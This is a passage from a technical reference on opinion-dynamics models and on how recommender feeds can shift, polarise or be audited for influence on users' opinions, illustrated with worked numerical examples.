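For large populations with random starting opinions, simulations suggest fairly sharp thresholds for consensus. In *On the Consensus Threshold for the Opinion Dynamics of Krause-Hegselmann*, Fortunato ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of ε and population size, updating people one at a time. The threshold for ε was between 0.195 and 0.202 when everyone could hear everyone else. It was 0.5 when people had a limited number of contacts, whether in a grid, a random network or a network with a few very popular members. The threshold for the Deffuant–Weisbuch model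 is also 0.5.

Li (2024), in *A straightforward proof of the critical value in the Hegselmann-Krause model*, proves that a large population almost surely reaches consensus when ε is at least 0.5. The threshold near 0.2 has been found in simulations but not proved.

Someone in the middle of the scale listens to everybody when the bound is 0.5, but ignores opinions across more than half of it when the bound is 0.2. If these simulations are a guide, a recommender that let users hear from a large sample of the population could make consensus easier even if it favoured no position.

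Fortunato also found an exception to the sharp thresholds. When everyone else listens only to one central person, who updates first, the chance of consensus rises gradually, from 0% at ε = 0.5 to 100% at ε = 2/3. At ε = 0.6 it is 60%, and the outcome depends on the central person's starting opinion.

In the DeGroot model, people reach the same consensus even if they all move more slowly. In the Deffuant–Weisbuch model, speed also affects the outcome. Starnini and colleagues explain that a small μ keeps people in intermediate positions for longer, which gives them time to draw others towards the centre. With a larger μ, the intermediate positions empty quickly and more people remain stranded near the extremes.

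### Six people and one permanent item

Six people with a confidence bound ε of 0.26 start at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The people at 0.3 and 0.6 ignore each other because they are 0.3 apart. Under the Hegselmann–Krause rule, the lower three move to their average of 0.2 and the upper three to 0.7 in one round, and nobody moves again.

Suppose a feed permanently shows everyone an item at 0.45. People treat it as one more opinion, so it influences only those whose own opinions are within 0.26 of it.

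| Round | First person | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Sixth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.263 | 0.263 | 0.638 | 0.638 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.294 | 0.294 | 0.294 | 0.606 | 0.606 | 0.606 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.567 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

In the first round, the people at 0.1 and 0.8 ignore the item because it is too far from their opinions. Averaging with their friends moves them to 0.2 and 0.7, where the item can influence them directly. By the third round the camps are 0.234 apart, close enough to influence each other again, so in the fourth everyone averages the same seven values and arrives at 0.45.

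Compared with a baseline in which no item is shown, the feed has raised three people's final opinions by 0.25 and lowered the other three's by 0.25. Its average influence is zero, even though it has ended the division.

If the feed instead shows items at 0.2 and 0.7, each camp hears an item that matches its own average. The camps form at 0.2 and 0.7, as they would with no feed. The personalised feed therefore has no influence compared with no feed, but it leaves each person 0.25 away from where they would have been with a feed that shows the item at 0.45.

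Everyone's opinion ends up exactly at the item's position because the example is symmetrical. More generally, Proskurnikov and Tempo report that opinions under this rule always settle when fixed sources are present, even if the sources hold different positions.

### Disagreement and polarization

Researchers use "polarization" for several things, and an auditor's conclusion can depend on which one they measure. Disagreement becomes polarization when opinions separate into distant groups and stay separated. Starnini and colleagues call a division into several groups fragmentation, and reserve polarization for a population with most people near opposite extremes and few in between. Affective polarization is hostility towards the other side, which a model with one number per person does not represent.

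Wang and colleagues define disagreement as the sum of squared differences across ties, Σ(x_i − x_j)² over pairs who are connected. They define polarization as the sum of squared distances from the average opinion. If the six people are split into camps of three at 0.2 and 0.7, and a single tie links the camps, disagreement is 0.25. If everyone has a tie to everyone in the other camp, disagreement is 2.25. Polarization is 0.375 in both cases. A platform could therefore reduce measured disagreement by cutting ties between the camps, without changing anyone's opinion.

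The polarization formula is also limited because it measures the spread of opinions and ignores whether they form groups. Six people with opinions spaced evenly from about 0.08 to 0.82 also score 0.375. An auditor has to look at the whole distribution of opinions to find out whether a feed has divided its users into camps.

The pattern of final opinions helps distinguish the mechanisms. Fixed sources can leave people spread out between them, as with Ana, Ben and Carla, while confidence bounds leave gaps wider than ε. But a gap doesn't prove there is a confidence bound, since people anchored to opinions in two distant camps may also stay in two camps.

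### How far averaging can move anyone

The DeGroot model keeps every opinion within the group's initial range, and all the rules so far have a similar limit. Let L be the lowest and U the highest value among the initial opinions and the positions of all sources that ever appear. Then every opinion always stays between L and U.

Every opinion stays between L and U because each person's next opinion is a weighted average of current opinions, initial opinions and source positions, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. These opinions and positions all lie between L and U at the start, so the next opinions do too, and the same argument applies to every later round.

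The argument covers the Friedkin–Johnsen, Hegselmann–Krause and Deffuant–Weisbuch models, and mixtures of them, because the weights may depend on opinions or on a recommender's choices.

The analysis has to include the sources as well as the users. Suppose the six people with ε = 0.26 see a permanent item at 0.95. It is too far away to affect the lower camp, which settles at 0.2 as before. But it is close enough to influence the people at 0.7 and 0.8, who pull the person at 0.6 along with them, and all three approach 0.95. The gap between the camps grows to 0.75, although the most distant pair was only 0.7 apart at the start. An auditor who knew only the users' initial opinions might conclude that something other than averaging caused the change.

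*Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* (Dandekar, Goel and Lee, 2012) proves that when the influence between each pair is mutual, repeated averaging can never increase the sum of squared differences across ties, weighted by the strength of each tie. This holds however strongly people prefer others like themselves, and even if some participants never change their opinions. But the sum includes ties to those fixed participants, so disagreement among the others can still grow. When Ana, Ben and Carla start at 0.5 between sources at 0 and 1, the total is 0.5, all of it between people and sources. At the end the total is 0.25, but half of it is among the three people, who began with no disagreement, so a survey of users alone would show an increase.

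Opinions that move beyond both the initial opinions and the sources need another mechanism. The simplest is repulsion, in which people move away from opinions that are too different from theirs. Starnini and colleagues describe a version by Jager and Amblard from 2005 that adds repulsion to the Deffuant–Weisbuch model. If two people are further apart than a threshold, person i moves to

x_i + μ(x_i − x_j).

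If the threshold is 0.3 and μ is 0.1, a meeting moves Ana from 0.4 to 0.36 and Ben from 0.8 to 0.84. Ana's new opinion is still a weighted sum of their old opinions, with a weight of 1.1 on hers and −0.1 on Ben's. The proof fails because of that negative weight. Repeated meetings would push both opinions off the scale, so modellers add rules to keep them within it.

Repulsion also limits the number of camps. Starnini and colleagues report that if people attract each other at distances up to the threshold and repel each other beyond it, the population ends in either consensus or exactly two camps. With a confidence bound but no repulsion, three or more camps can remain.

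### Biased assimilation

Dandekar and colleagues wanted to explain how opinions become more extreme without assuming that people push each other's opinions apart. They drew on psychological experiments in which people with opposing views read the same inconclusive evidence and became more extreme. The apparent cause was biased assimilation, in which people accept evidence that suits their views and criticize the rest.

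In their model an opinion of 0.8 offers 0.8 of support for the position at 1 and 0.2 of support for the position at 0. A listener at x multiplies the support for 1 by xᵇ and the support for 0 by (1 − x)ᵇ, where b is the strength of the bias. With s_i as the weighted sum of the neighbours' opinions and d_i as the total weight on neighbours, the new opinion is

x_i(t+1) = (w_ii x_i + x_iᵇ s_i) / (w_ii + x_iᵇ s_i + (1 − x_i)ᵇ (d_i − s_i)).

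The weights here need not sum to 1, since the denominator rescales the result. When b is 0, there is no bias and the rule is the same as DeGroot's. For any larger b, the new opinion stays between 0 and 1 because the numerator can never exceed the denominator, but it can fall outside the range of the opinions used to compute it.

Suppose two equal camps start at 0.6 and 0.4. Each person has four ties within their own camp for every tie to the other, and gives no separate weight to their own opinion. A person in the upper camp hears an average of 0.56. Under DeGroot's rule that person moves to 0.56, but with b = 1 they move to about 0.66, higher than anyone's starting opinion.

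The long-run outcome depends on b and on h, the ratio of ties within a camp to ties across camps. Dandekar and colleagues prove that the camps go to 1 and 0 if b is at least 1. If b is below 2/(h + 1), which is 0.4 here, everyone ends up at 0.5. If b is between these two thresholds, the camps settle on either side of 0.5. When b is 0.5, they settle at about 0.87 and 0.13, so camps that start at 0.6 and 0.4 move further apart, while camps that start at 0.95 and 0.05 move slightly closer together. In this model, a preference for similar people is therefore not enough to drive the camps apart, but it helps a moderate bias do so.

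When people see a constant stream of content and b is above 1, there is a tipping point. People above it move all the way to 1, while people below it move to 0. With b = 2 and content that averages 0.6, the tipping point is 0.4. Someone at 0.3 moves down, away from the content, which looks just like repulsion. But someone at 0.5 moves up, passes 0.6 and keeps going, which repulsion would not cause. An auditor who recruited only users below 0.4 could easily confuse the two mechanisms.

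### What sets the mechanisms apart

Two situations make the models particularly easy to tell apart: a group that already agrees, and a temporary push, such as a week of unusual content followed by a return to the usual feed.

| Mechanism | A group that starts in agreement at 0.6 | After a temporary push |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Stays at 0.6 | Opinions return to where they were heading before |
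| Fixed sources | Drifts apart if people hear the sources in different proportions | Opinions return to positions set by the sources |
| Confidence bound | Stays at 0.6 | The change can be permanent |
| Biased assimilation | Moves together towards 1 | The change can be permanent if someone crosses a tipping point |
| Repulsion | Stays at 0.6 | The change can be permanent if people come close enough to attract each other |

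In the six-person example, the outcome depends on how long the push lasts. If the item at 0.45 disappears after two rounds, the camps are 0.31 apart and stay at 0.294 and 0.606 permanently. If it disappears after three rounds, the camps are close enough to influence each other and move the rest of the way to 0.45 without it. Anchored people would drift back in either case, so measuring opinions only while the content is still in the feed could not show whether a change would last.

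Anchoring and fixed sources both make a push wear off, but only anchoring gives people's first opinions a lasting effect. Two users with the same friends, feed and trust weights eventually agree if fixed sources are the only influence besides their friends, but never agree if they are anchored to different first opinions.

Confidence bounds are the only one of these mechanisms in which distant content has no effect while slightly closer content can have a large one. An experiment that tested only extreme posts might find no influence and miss the effect of a moderate post. Biased assimilation is the only one in which like-minded people become more extreme just by listening to each other. Outside the table, Starnini and colleagues describe the same pattern under directional updating, in which any message on one side of neutral pushes people further towards that side, even people already more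 extreme than the message.

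## Ways of writing a recommender into the models

Modellers have added recommenders to opinion averaging in three main forms. In the simplest, the recommender is one more source, to which every user gives some weight. In another, it adds no content of its own but decides how much weight users give one another. In the most realistic, it learns from clicks what to show, so content and users' opinions influence each other. The forms differ in how much a feed can change people's opinions and in what happens when someone turns it off, so an auditor needs to know which one a real feed resembles.

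### A source with a constant weight

Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks*, treat the recommender as an artificial user whose opinion is the position of the item it recommends. Everyone sees the same item at any one time, as with a television news channel. Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization*, let the item differ from user to user. If everyone has the same anchoring a and the same recommender weight c, the rule is

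x_i(t+1) = a x_i(0) + c r_i(t) + (1 − a − c) Σ_j w_ij x_j(t).

As before, the trust weights w_ij divide up the rest.

Suppose first that nobody is anchored and that the feed always shows everyone content at r. Subtracting r from both sides and repeating the step gives

x(t) − r = (1 − c)ᵗ Wᵗ (x(0) − r).

Averaging with W can never increase the largest distance from r, and the factor (1 − c)ᵗ shrinks that distance towards zero. In the DeGroot model, everyone therefore ends up at r whether c is 0.05 or 0.0005, and c only determines how fast the feed moves them there.

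With anchoring, Chandrasekaran and colleagues' formula for the steady state implies that r has a share of c/(a + c) in everyone's final opinion, whatever the network. Initial opinions make up the rest. If everyone starts at the same opinion, the share of the gap to r that the feed has closed after t rounds is

[c/(a + c)] × [1 − (1 − a − c)ᵗ].

For c = 0.05, this is how the two models compare:

| Round | Share of the gap closed, no anchoring | Share of the gap closed, anchoring of 0.2 |
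|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Eventually | 1 | 0.20 |

The first round is the same in both columns because everyone moves by c times the gap, with or without anchoring. If the group starts at 0.4 and the feed is at 0.8, the two predictions differ by only about 0.01 after three rounds but by 0.18 after twenty. A short audit, like the one-week audit of Ana, might therefore estimate c quite accurately without showing how far the feed will eventually move people's opinions.

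Sprenger and colleagues also ask how far a recommender could move people's opinions. They compute the steady state with the feed fixed at 0 and then at 1, and every steady state that a common feed can produce lies between the two. When a and c are the same for everyone, the distance between these limits is c/(a + c) for each person. A group that starts at 0.4, with a = 0.2 and c = 0.05, could end up anywhere from 0.32 to 0.52. A regulator could use such a range without knowing what the feed shows, but would still need to estimate a and c.

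Holding r constant is an assumption that Schüepp and colleagues drop. In their model, content creators adapt to their audience, so creators and users move towards each other. They also prove that in the steady state, more influence from friends means less from recommended content, and vice versa.

The weight may not be constant either. Sprenger and colleagues assume that a recommendation influences users even if they never open it. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, assume that it counts only when the user clicks. Otherwise its weight goes to the user's initial opinion and friends, in proportion to their existing weights. Some users in their model also cut their probability of clicking by a constant factor whenever their opinion has moved too far from their initial one. If the recommendations and their friends' opinions are both far enough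 from that initial opinion, the probability almost surely falls to zero. The feed can still influence these users through friends who click. A log of what the feed showed them would change little as they stopped clicking, so an auditor would also need to record clicks.

### Recommendations that users reject

With a constant weight, the most distant recommendation always has the largest effect. *On personal recommendations in social networks* drops this assumption. Opinions run from −1 to 1, nobody is anchored, and the rule is

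x_i(t+1) = (1 − c) Σ_j w_ij x_j(t) + c r exp(−β(r − x_i(t))²),

where β measures how quickly people become less receptive as a recommendation gets further from their opinion. If the item matches the user's opinion, the exponential is 1 and the item acts like any other source. If it is far away, the exponential is close to 0 and the user reacts as though the feed had shown a neutral item at 0.

If the feed permanently broadcasts one item with a positive position r to everyone, agreement at r is always a possible outcome. When β is greater than 2, a second stable outcome can appear once r passes a threshold, which is 0.7835 for β = 4. Solving the equation for β = 4 shows that a broadcast at 0.7 brings any group whose members already agree with each other to 0.7. With a broadcast at 0.9, such a group goes to 0.9 if it starts above about 0.55, but ends up at about 0.05 if it starts lower. A group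 that starts at 0.3 would therefore rise to 0.7 under the milder broadcast and fall to about 0.05 under the stronger one.

This result depends on the questionable assumption that a rejected recommendation pulls people towards neutral. Someone who dismisses a post might just as well keep their current opinion. If the weight of a rejected recommendation went back to the user's own opinion, a group at 0.3 would rise slowly to 0.9 and the second outcome would disappear. An auditor who saw users move away from extreme content would have evidence for some form of rejection, but not necessarily for this one.

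### A setter of the weights between users

Much of a social media feed consists of posts by other users. A recommender that only selects and reorders those posts changes the trust matrix and has no position of its own. In *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2024), the recommender compares users' opinions at every step and connects only users whose opinions are similar enough. If it connects everyone within a fixed distance and gives them equal weight, the result is the Hegselmann–Krause model, with the platform's cutoff in place of a confidence bound. The same limit on the number of final groups therefore applies on a single issue.

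Chen and colleagues ran simulations that started from 14 users' ratings of three businesses on the review site Yelp. The simulated users split into several groups with a cutoff of 0.4 and reached consensus with one of 0.9.

The final opinions look the same whether users ignore distant views or the platform hides them. An auditor could distinguish the two by showing people posts from beyond the cutoff. People would respond if the platform had been hiding such posts, but not if they had a confidence bound of their own.

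Changing the weights can also move a consensus. In the earlier line of three people, Ana, Ben and Carla started at 0, 0.2 and 1 and agreed on 0.35. Suppose a feed shows Ben more of Carla's posts and fewer of Ana's, so that his weight on Carla rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and his weight on Ana falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Solving s = sW again gives influence weights of 0.125 for Ana, 0.5 for Ben and 0.375 for Carla. The consensus rises by 0.125 to 0.475, even though the feed shows only what the three people posted.

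For a single round, moving weight between friends has the same effect as adding a source. Ben's next opinion is 0.42 instead of 0.32. The difference of 0.1 is the weight the feed moved (0.1) times the distance between Carla's opinion and Ana's (1). This has the same form as the earlier formula for a recommender's one-step influence, c × (r − b).

The equivalence does not hold over many rounds. A permanent source at 1 would eventually move all three people to 1, whereas under reordering Carla's opinion falls to meet the others'. A recommender that only reorders users' posts can never move anyone outside the range of opinions that users already hold. If an auditor estimated c from Ben's first round and treated the feed as a fixed source, the long-run prediction would be far too high.

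### A closed loop that learns from clicks

Neither form so far explains why a feed shows what it does. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, model one user and a news aggregator that wants clicks. Opinions run from −1 to 1, and every article takes one of two positions, −1 or 1. After showing one article of each kind, the aggregator repeats these steps:

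1. It compares the share of clicks that each position has earned so far. It shows the more successful position with probability 1 − q and the other with probability q, which is the exploration rate.
2. The user clicks with probability ½ + ½xp, where x is the user's opinion and p is the article's position. A user at 0.6 clicks on 80% of articles at 1 and 20% of articles at −1.
3. The user's opinion becomes a x(0) + c p + (1 − a − c) x(t), whether or not the user clicked.

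The third step assumes that a headline is enough to influence someone. It also gives every article the same weight, however much the user dislikes it. Users' bias directly affects only what they click, so it can influence their opinions only through what the aggregator shows them next.

In the simulations, one position usually comes to dominate the feed. If that position is 1, the articles have an average position of 1 − 2q, and the user's opinion settles on average at

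[a x(0) + c(1 − 2q)]/(a + c).

A fixed source at 1 − 2q would produce the same result, so the recommender's share is again c/(a + c). In one of Rossi and colleagues' examples, a and c are both 0.15, q is 0.05 and the user starts at 0.3. The formula puts the user at 0.6 if articles at 1 dominate and at −0.3 if articles at −1 do, so the same person can end up on either side of the issue, depending on chance. If the feed picked articles at random, the user would settle around 0.15.

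If the user's initial opinion is further from 0 than (c/a)(1 − 2q), only one side can dominate in the long run. This threshold is 0.45 when a is 0.2, c is 0.1 and q is 0.05.

Compared with a random feed, the recommender shifts the user's opinion up or down by c(1 − 2q)/(a + c), which is 0.45 in the example with equal weights. Users who start at 0 are equally likely to shift in either direction, so the average influence is again zero. Comparing the spread of opinions would still reveal the effect.

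Rossi and colleagues find that most users become more extreme. But according to the formula, a user whose own side dominates the feed becomes more extreme only if they start below 1 − 2q, so someone who starts at 0.95 would become slightly more moderate.

More extreme users also click more. The click rate is 77% for the user who settles at 0.6, compared with 50% under a random feed. For a user who starts at 0, the increase in the click rate equals (a + c)/(2c) times the square of the shift in opinion. The exploration rate does not appear in this relation, so changing it cannot improve the trade-off between clicks and influence. When a and c are equal, a shift of 0.45 raises the click rate by about 20 percentage points. Halving the shift, by raising q to 0.275, would remove three quarters of that gain.

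Much of the extremity arises because the aggregator has no moderate articles to show. Sprenger and colleagues' recommender is also designed to increase engagement, but it can choose any position and must show everyone the same item. Its best immediate choice is the average opinion. If two users start at 0.2 and 0.8, listen only to themselves and the feed, and have a = 0.2 and c = 0.05, they end up closer together, at 0.26 and 0.74. In Davidson and Ye's simulations, neutral content reduced polarization when only a few positions were available, and so did letting popular content spread to everyone. Populations that began mostly neutral were more likely to polarize, while those already polarized did not become more polarized.

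Friends can also change the outcome. *Social Learning under Platform Influence* (Candogan, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) models DeGroot users on a platform that shows each of them content from whichever of two media outlets, at −1 and 1, is closer to their current opinion. Unlike a fixed source, this platform pulls different users in different directions, and its pull on a user reverses when their opinion crosses 0. Let k be the strength with which two friends pull each other and g the strength with which the platform pulls each of them. If the friends stay on opposite sides of 0, the gap between their opinions settles at 2g/(2k + g), regardless of where they started.

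When g equals k, the final gap is 2/3, so two friends who start at −0.8 and 0.8 move closer together, while two who start at −0.2 and 0.2 move further apart. Without the platform, the first pair would have agreed completely, so the platform kept them apart. Someone who only compared surveys from before and after would instead conclude that it reduced polarization between them.

A weaker platform can lead to a more extreme result. If g is a tenth of k and the friends start at 0.9 and −0.1, the first soon pulls the second above 0. The platform then shows both of them content at 1, and both end up at 1. With no platform they would have met at 0.4, and with g equal to k they would have settled at 1/3 and −1/3. Candogan and colleagues prove that two large, densely connected communities behave approximately like these two friends.

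### When influence counts as steering

Rossi and colleagues' aggregator changes opinions without representing them. This counts as steering if the term covers any shift away from where a baseline feed would have left opinions, but not if someone must have intended the shift.

Several recent designs do aim to influence users' opinions. Chen and colleagues use reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to control outside accounts that try to bring users to a chosen opinion with little effort. The recommender treats these accounts like any other users, so the aim is that of the people running them, not the platform's. Chandrasekaran and colleagues build the aim into the recommender itself, which balances clicks against a penalty for opinions far from neutral. It estimates opinions from clicks, without observing them directly, and learns how they respond to what it shows.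 In simulations it reduced polarization considerably while keeping engagement high. The recommender is still choosing content for its effect on what users think, though many people would approve of its goal.

A recommender can also steer opinions as a means of getting clicks. One version of Sprenger and colleagues' recommender has engagement as its only objective, but it predicts how opinions will respond to its choices and plans accordingly.

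Other recommenders change opinions as a side effect. The one in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* learns people's preferences as if they were fixed, but the preferences move towards whatever it recommends. The more it relies on what it has already learned instead of exploring, the more it can polarize users.

*LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026) tests language models that reorder lists of videos, using artificial viewing histories, each on one topic and with a consistent political lean. Every model moved videos with the same lean up the list, including one that was instructed to personalize the list without any mention of partisanship. The models did not always favour the more extreme videos on the user's side, and the results varied by topic. The experiment shows how a partisan feed can arise without anyone intending it, but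 it measured only rankings, so it does not show whether such a feed would change opinions.

A third approach does not consider aims. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* proposes penalizing a recommender when opinions depart from the equilibrium they would reach without it. If the reward for engagement is too large relative to the penalties, there may be no best recommendation policy, or the policy may make opinions unstable.

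In this reference, influence means departure from a baseline. It seems clearest to reserve "steering" for influence that someone intends or that the recommender's objective rewards, including as a means to clicks. The averaging equations contain only weights and positions, so a feed that promotes r on purpose produces the same opinions as one that does so by accident if their weights are the same. Opinion data can therefore establish influence, but establishing steering requires other evidence.

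Evidence of steering has to come from the recommender's objective, from internal documents or from how the recommender treats different users. *On personal recommendations in social networks* derives the fastest way to move everyone's opinion to 1 when people reject distant items. The feed shows each user an item slightly more positive than their current opinion, then more positive items as their opinion rises. With β = 4, a user at −0.5 sees an item at 0.18 and a user at 0.5 sees one at 0.68. A recommender that only follows clicks would show these two users items on opposite sides of 0.

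An exposure audit could look for this pattern by checking whether the feed leads users in the same direction wherever they start. The pattern would not prove intent, since a feed that showed everyone the same popular post at 1 would produce it too.

### Switching the feed off

Suppose a platform shows everyone content at r for 20 rounds, with c = 0.05, and then turns the feed off. Users give the feed's weight back to their friends and their own current opinions. Without anchoring, a group that started in agreement has moved 0.64 of the way to r when the feed is turned off, and it stays there because nothing pulls it back. With an anchoring of 0.2, the group has moved 0.20 of the way and then loses a fifth of its remaining shift each round, which leaves 0.10 after three rounds and 0.02 after ten.

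Switching the feed off is therefore a useful test even after a short exposure. If the feed runs for only three rounds, the two models predict nearly the same shift. Three rounds after it stops, the group without anchoring has kept the whole shift, while the anchored group has lost about half. An auditor can make this comparison without knowing c. But the prediction assumes that no other source takes the feed's place. If the platform replaced the feed with content at b and users gave it the same weight, a group without anchoring would drift to b.

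The results are very different when the feed changes for only one user. Suppose the user's friends have a steady average opinion of m, and the user gives no weight to their own last opinion. With the feed off, the user's opinion is a x(0) + (1 − a)m. With it on, the opinion is a x(0) + cr + (1 − a − c)m. The difference is

c(r − m).

The effect appears one round after the feed is switched on and disappears one round after the feed is switched off. Anchoring cancels out, so this experiment cannot distinguish the two models.

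The table shows the long-run shifts for c = 0.05 when everyone starts at 0.4 and the feed is at 0.8.

| | No anchoring | Anchoring of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feed on for everyone | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Feed then off for everyone | 0.4 | 0 |
| Feed on for one user | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Feed then off for that user | 0 | 0 |

Without anchoring, the feed's effect on the whole platform is twenty times its effect on one user. A single user's friends keep pulling them back, but when the feed reaches the whole platform, the friends' opinions move too. Even an exact measurement of c(r − m) from an experiment on scattered individuals could therefore be of little use for estimating the feed's effect on a population.

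Treating more people does not solve the problem. Suppose the feed is on for a random half of a well-mixed population without anchoring. After 20 rounds, the difference between the two halves has fallen from 0.02 to about 0.012, while the average opinion has risen by about 0.16. The people without the feed have been hearing from the people with it. Eventually everyone reaches r and the difference vanishes. An auditor who looked only at the difference would conclude that the feed's influence was fading.

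Most people also give some weight to their own last opinion. If that weight is v, the contrast for a single user grows to c(r − m)/(1 − v) but takes longer to appear. With v = 0.7 it is about 0.067, and 66% of it appears in the first three rounds. After the recommender is switched off, the shift disappears equally fast if the feed's weight goes back to the user's friends. If the weight goes to the user's own opinion instead, only 58% of the shift disappears in three rounds, and none of it disappears for a user with no friends and no anchoring.

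Switching the ranked feed on can also have a different effect from switching it off, because the two changes involve different people. Suppose the friends of users who chose a chronological feed have an average opinion of 0.4, while the friends of users of the ranked feed average 0.7. If the ranked feed shows content at 0.8, c is 0.05 and nobody gives weight to their own last opinion, switching it on raises the first group by 0.02, while switching it off lowers the second group by only 0.005. Every weight is constant and the effect of switching off is complete after one round, but an auditor might take the difference as a sign that the feed's influence persists. The influence can also really persist if the feed changes whom people follow, as in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X. To tell the two explanations apart, an auditor would have to compare users whose friends hold similar opinions.

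## What opinion data can and cannot reveal

The models so far start from known weights and predict opinions. An auditor has to infer the weights, including the recommender's, from recorded opinions. The third premise of the argument, that a recommender's influence leaves distinctive signs in the data, holds only if different weights produce different opinion records.

### What consensus erases

In the DeGroot model, opinions reveal less about the network the longer an auditor waits. Ana, Ben and Carla, the three people in a line, started at 0, 0.2 and 1 and agreed on 0.35. An auditor who arrives after that sees an opinion of 0.35 for each of them. Wai and colleagues point out that the final opinions no longer contain information about the network.

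Knowing the initial opinions helps only a little. After enough discussions with different starting points, the auditor could work out the influence weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. But the trust matrix has six independent unknowns, since each of its three rows sums to 1, and the influence weights supply only two independent numbers. If all three people gave Ana a weight of 0.25, Ben 0.5 and Carla 0.25, every discussion would end with the same opinions as before, although Ana and Carla would now hear each other directly. For n people, the trust matrix has n(n − 1) independent unknowns, and the final opinions supply only n − 1 independent numbers.

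Recording opinions before they converge avoids this problem, but only if the records include every round. Ana never hears Carla, whose opinion reaches her through Ben. If a survey records only every second round, the auditor estimates W², the combined effect of two rounds, and wrongly concludes that Ana gives Carla a weight of 0.08. Outsiders rarely know how long a round lasts, so they may not notice the mistake.

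### Fixed sources as probes

Wai and colleagues propose a method that needs only settled opinions. It relies on sources with fixed opinions, which prevent consensus when they differ. The auditor knows these fixed opinions and infers the network's structure from the opinions that the other members settle on.

Let z be the list of the sources' positions and y the list of everyone else's settled opinions. Once opinions stop changing, y = Dy + Bz, where D contains the weights that users give themselves and one another, and B the weights they give the sources. Solving for y and putting many discussions side by side gives

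Y = (I − D)⁻¹ B Z.

Each column of Z lists the sources' positions in one discussion, and the matching column of Y lists the users' settled opinions. The inverse (I − D)⁻¹ equals I + D + D² + …, which adds up the influence that reaches a user directly from a source, through one friend, through two friends and so on. The auditor knows Z, observes Y and wants to find B and D. The auditor needs at least as many discussions as sources, and the sources' positions must vary independently, because nobody can separate the effects of two sources that always agree.

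Extra discussions cannot make up for having too few sources. In the earlier line with one source next to Ana and another next to Carla, Ana settled at 0.25, Ben at 0.5 and Carla at 0.75 when the sources' opinions were 0 and 1. Apart from the weight on her own opinion, Ana gave equal weight to her source and Ben. She would also settle at 0.25 if she gave two thirds of that weight to her source and one third to Carla. Both sets of weights lead to the same final opinions whatever the two sources' opinions are, so more discussions with those sources could not show which set is right. Adding a third source that Ben hears would make it possible to tell them apart.

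The number of probes needed depends on what the auditor already knows about the network. Wai and colleagues simulated 60 users who each listened to about six others. About 20 probes were enough when the auditor knew who listened to whom. Without that knowledge there are too many unknown weights, so the method assumes that the trust matrix is sparse (most of its entries are zero) and searches for the matrix that fits the data with the fewest links. Finding it exactly is impractical for large networks, so the simulations minimized the total weight between users instead. With each user connected to five randomly chosen probes, 33 probes recovered the weights almost perfectly.

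Wai and colleagues also prove that the sparsest solution is the right one, with a probability that tends to 1 as the population grows, if each user hears a suitable fixed number of random probes. Their rule of thumb for very large populations is

number of probes ≥ 2p × number of users,

where p is the largest share of the other users that anyone listens to. This is optimistic for small groups. It would suggest 12 probes in the simulation, where the full condition requires about 36.

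The theorem also assumes that the probes are influential. Its conditions imply that the probes together receive more than half of the attention that users do not give themselves. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the simulations worked with slightly less. However, a feed with a recommender weight of 0.05 could be a very weak probe.

The estimate was less accurate in a test on a real network. Wai and colleagues took Facebook friendships at Reed College, treated 180 students as fixed sources and simulated the opinions of 666 others. The normalized squared error was 0.1035, so a typical error was about a third the size of a typical weight, but the estimate still reproduced the network's two main clusters. Although the network was real, the simulated opinions followed the averaging rule exactly. Other simulations suggest that networks with a few very popular members, such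 as those on social media, are harder to recover.

Random variation is less of an obstacle. If the weights fluctuate from round to round, opinions never settle, but their average over time converges to the steady state. The auditor can estimate the steady state from observations at scattered moments without knowing how many rounds passed between them.

### Where opinions settle, but not how fast

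Even perfect data of this kind cannot reveal how much weight users give their own opinions. Suppose Ana gives her own opinion a weight of v, and everything else she hears averages m. Her settled opinion x satisfies x = vx + (1 − v)m, so x = m for any v below 1. As a result, infinitely many trust matrices fit the same steady states, as Wai and colleagues prove. The data can still determine relative trust, which is how each user divides attention among everyone else.

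The missing weight controls how fast Ana's opinion changes. If m stays constant, the distance between her opinion and m halves in about seven rounds when v is 0.9 and in about 69 rounds when v is 0.99. An auditor could therefore know exactly what opinion a feed will eventually lead her to without knowing whether that will take a month or a year.

The recommender weight has the same problem. One user might have v = 0.7 and c = 0.05, and another v = 0.4 and c = 0.1. Both give the recommender a sixth of the weight they do not place on their own opinions, so steady-state data cannot distinguish them, although the feed moves the second user twice as far in the first round. Two surveys taken a known time apart, while opinions are still changing, would show how fast they change. An effect audit therefore needs both early and late measurements.

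### When a feed could serve as a probe

A recommender shows different content to different people, as a set of probes must. But for the method to work, the auditor would need a log of what each user saw, with a position for every item. The content would also have to vary for reasons unrelated to users' opinions, whereas ordinary personalization ties content to those opinions.

In the extreme case, the feed always matches the user's current opinion, which has the same effect as giving that opinion extra weight. If the feed reduces attention to all other sources by the same proportion, it slows change but does not alter where opinions settle, so steady-state data cannot reveal its influence.

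Showing everyone the same item does not help either. If that item is the only fixed source and nobody is anchored, all users end up at its position, and the data again contain no information about the network. A platform would have to give different users different positions and rearrange them between discussions. Wai and colleagues note that a few sources that move around a network can replace many stationary ones. A recommender could easily move sources this way, but an outside auditor usually could not.

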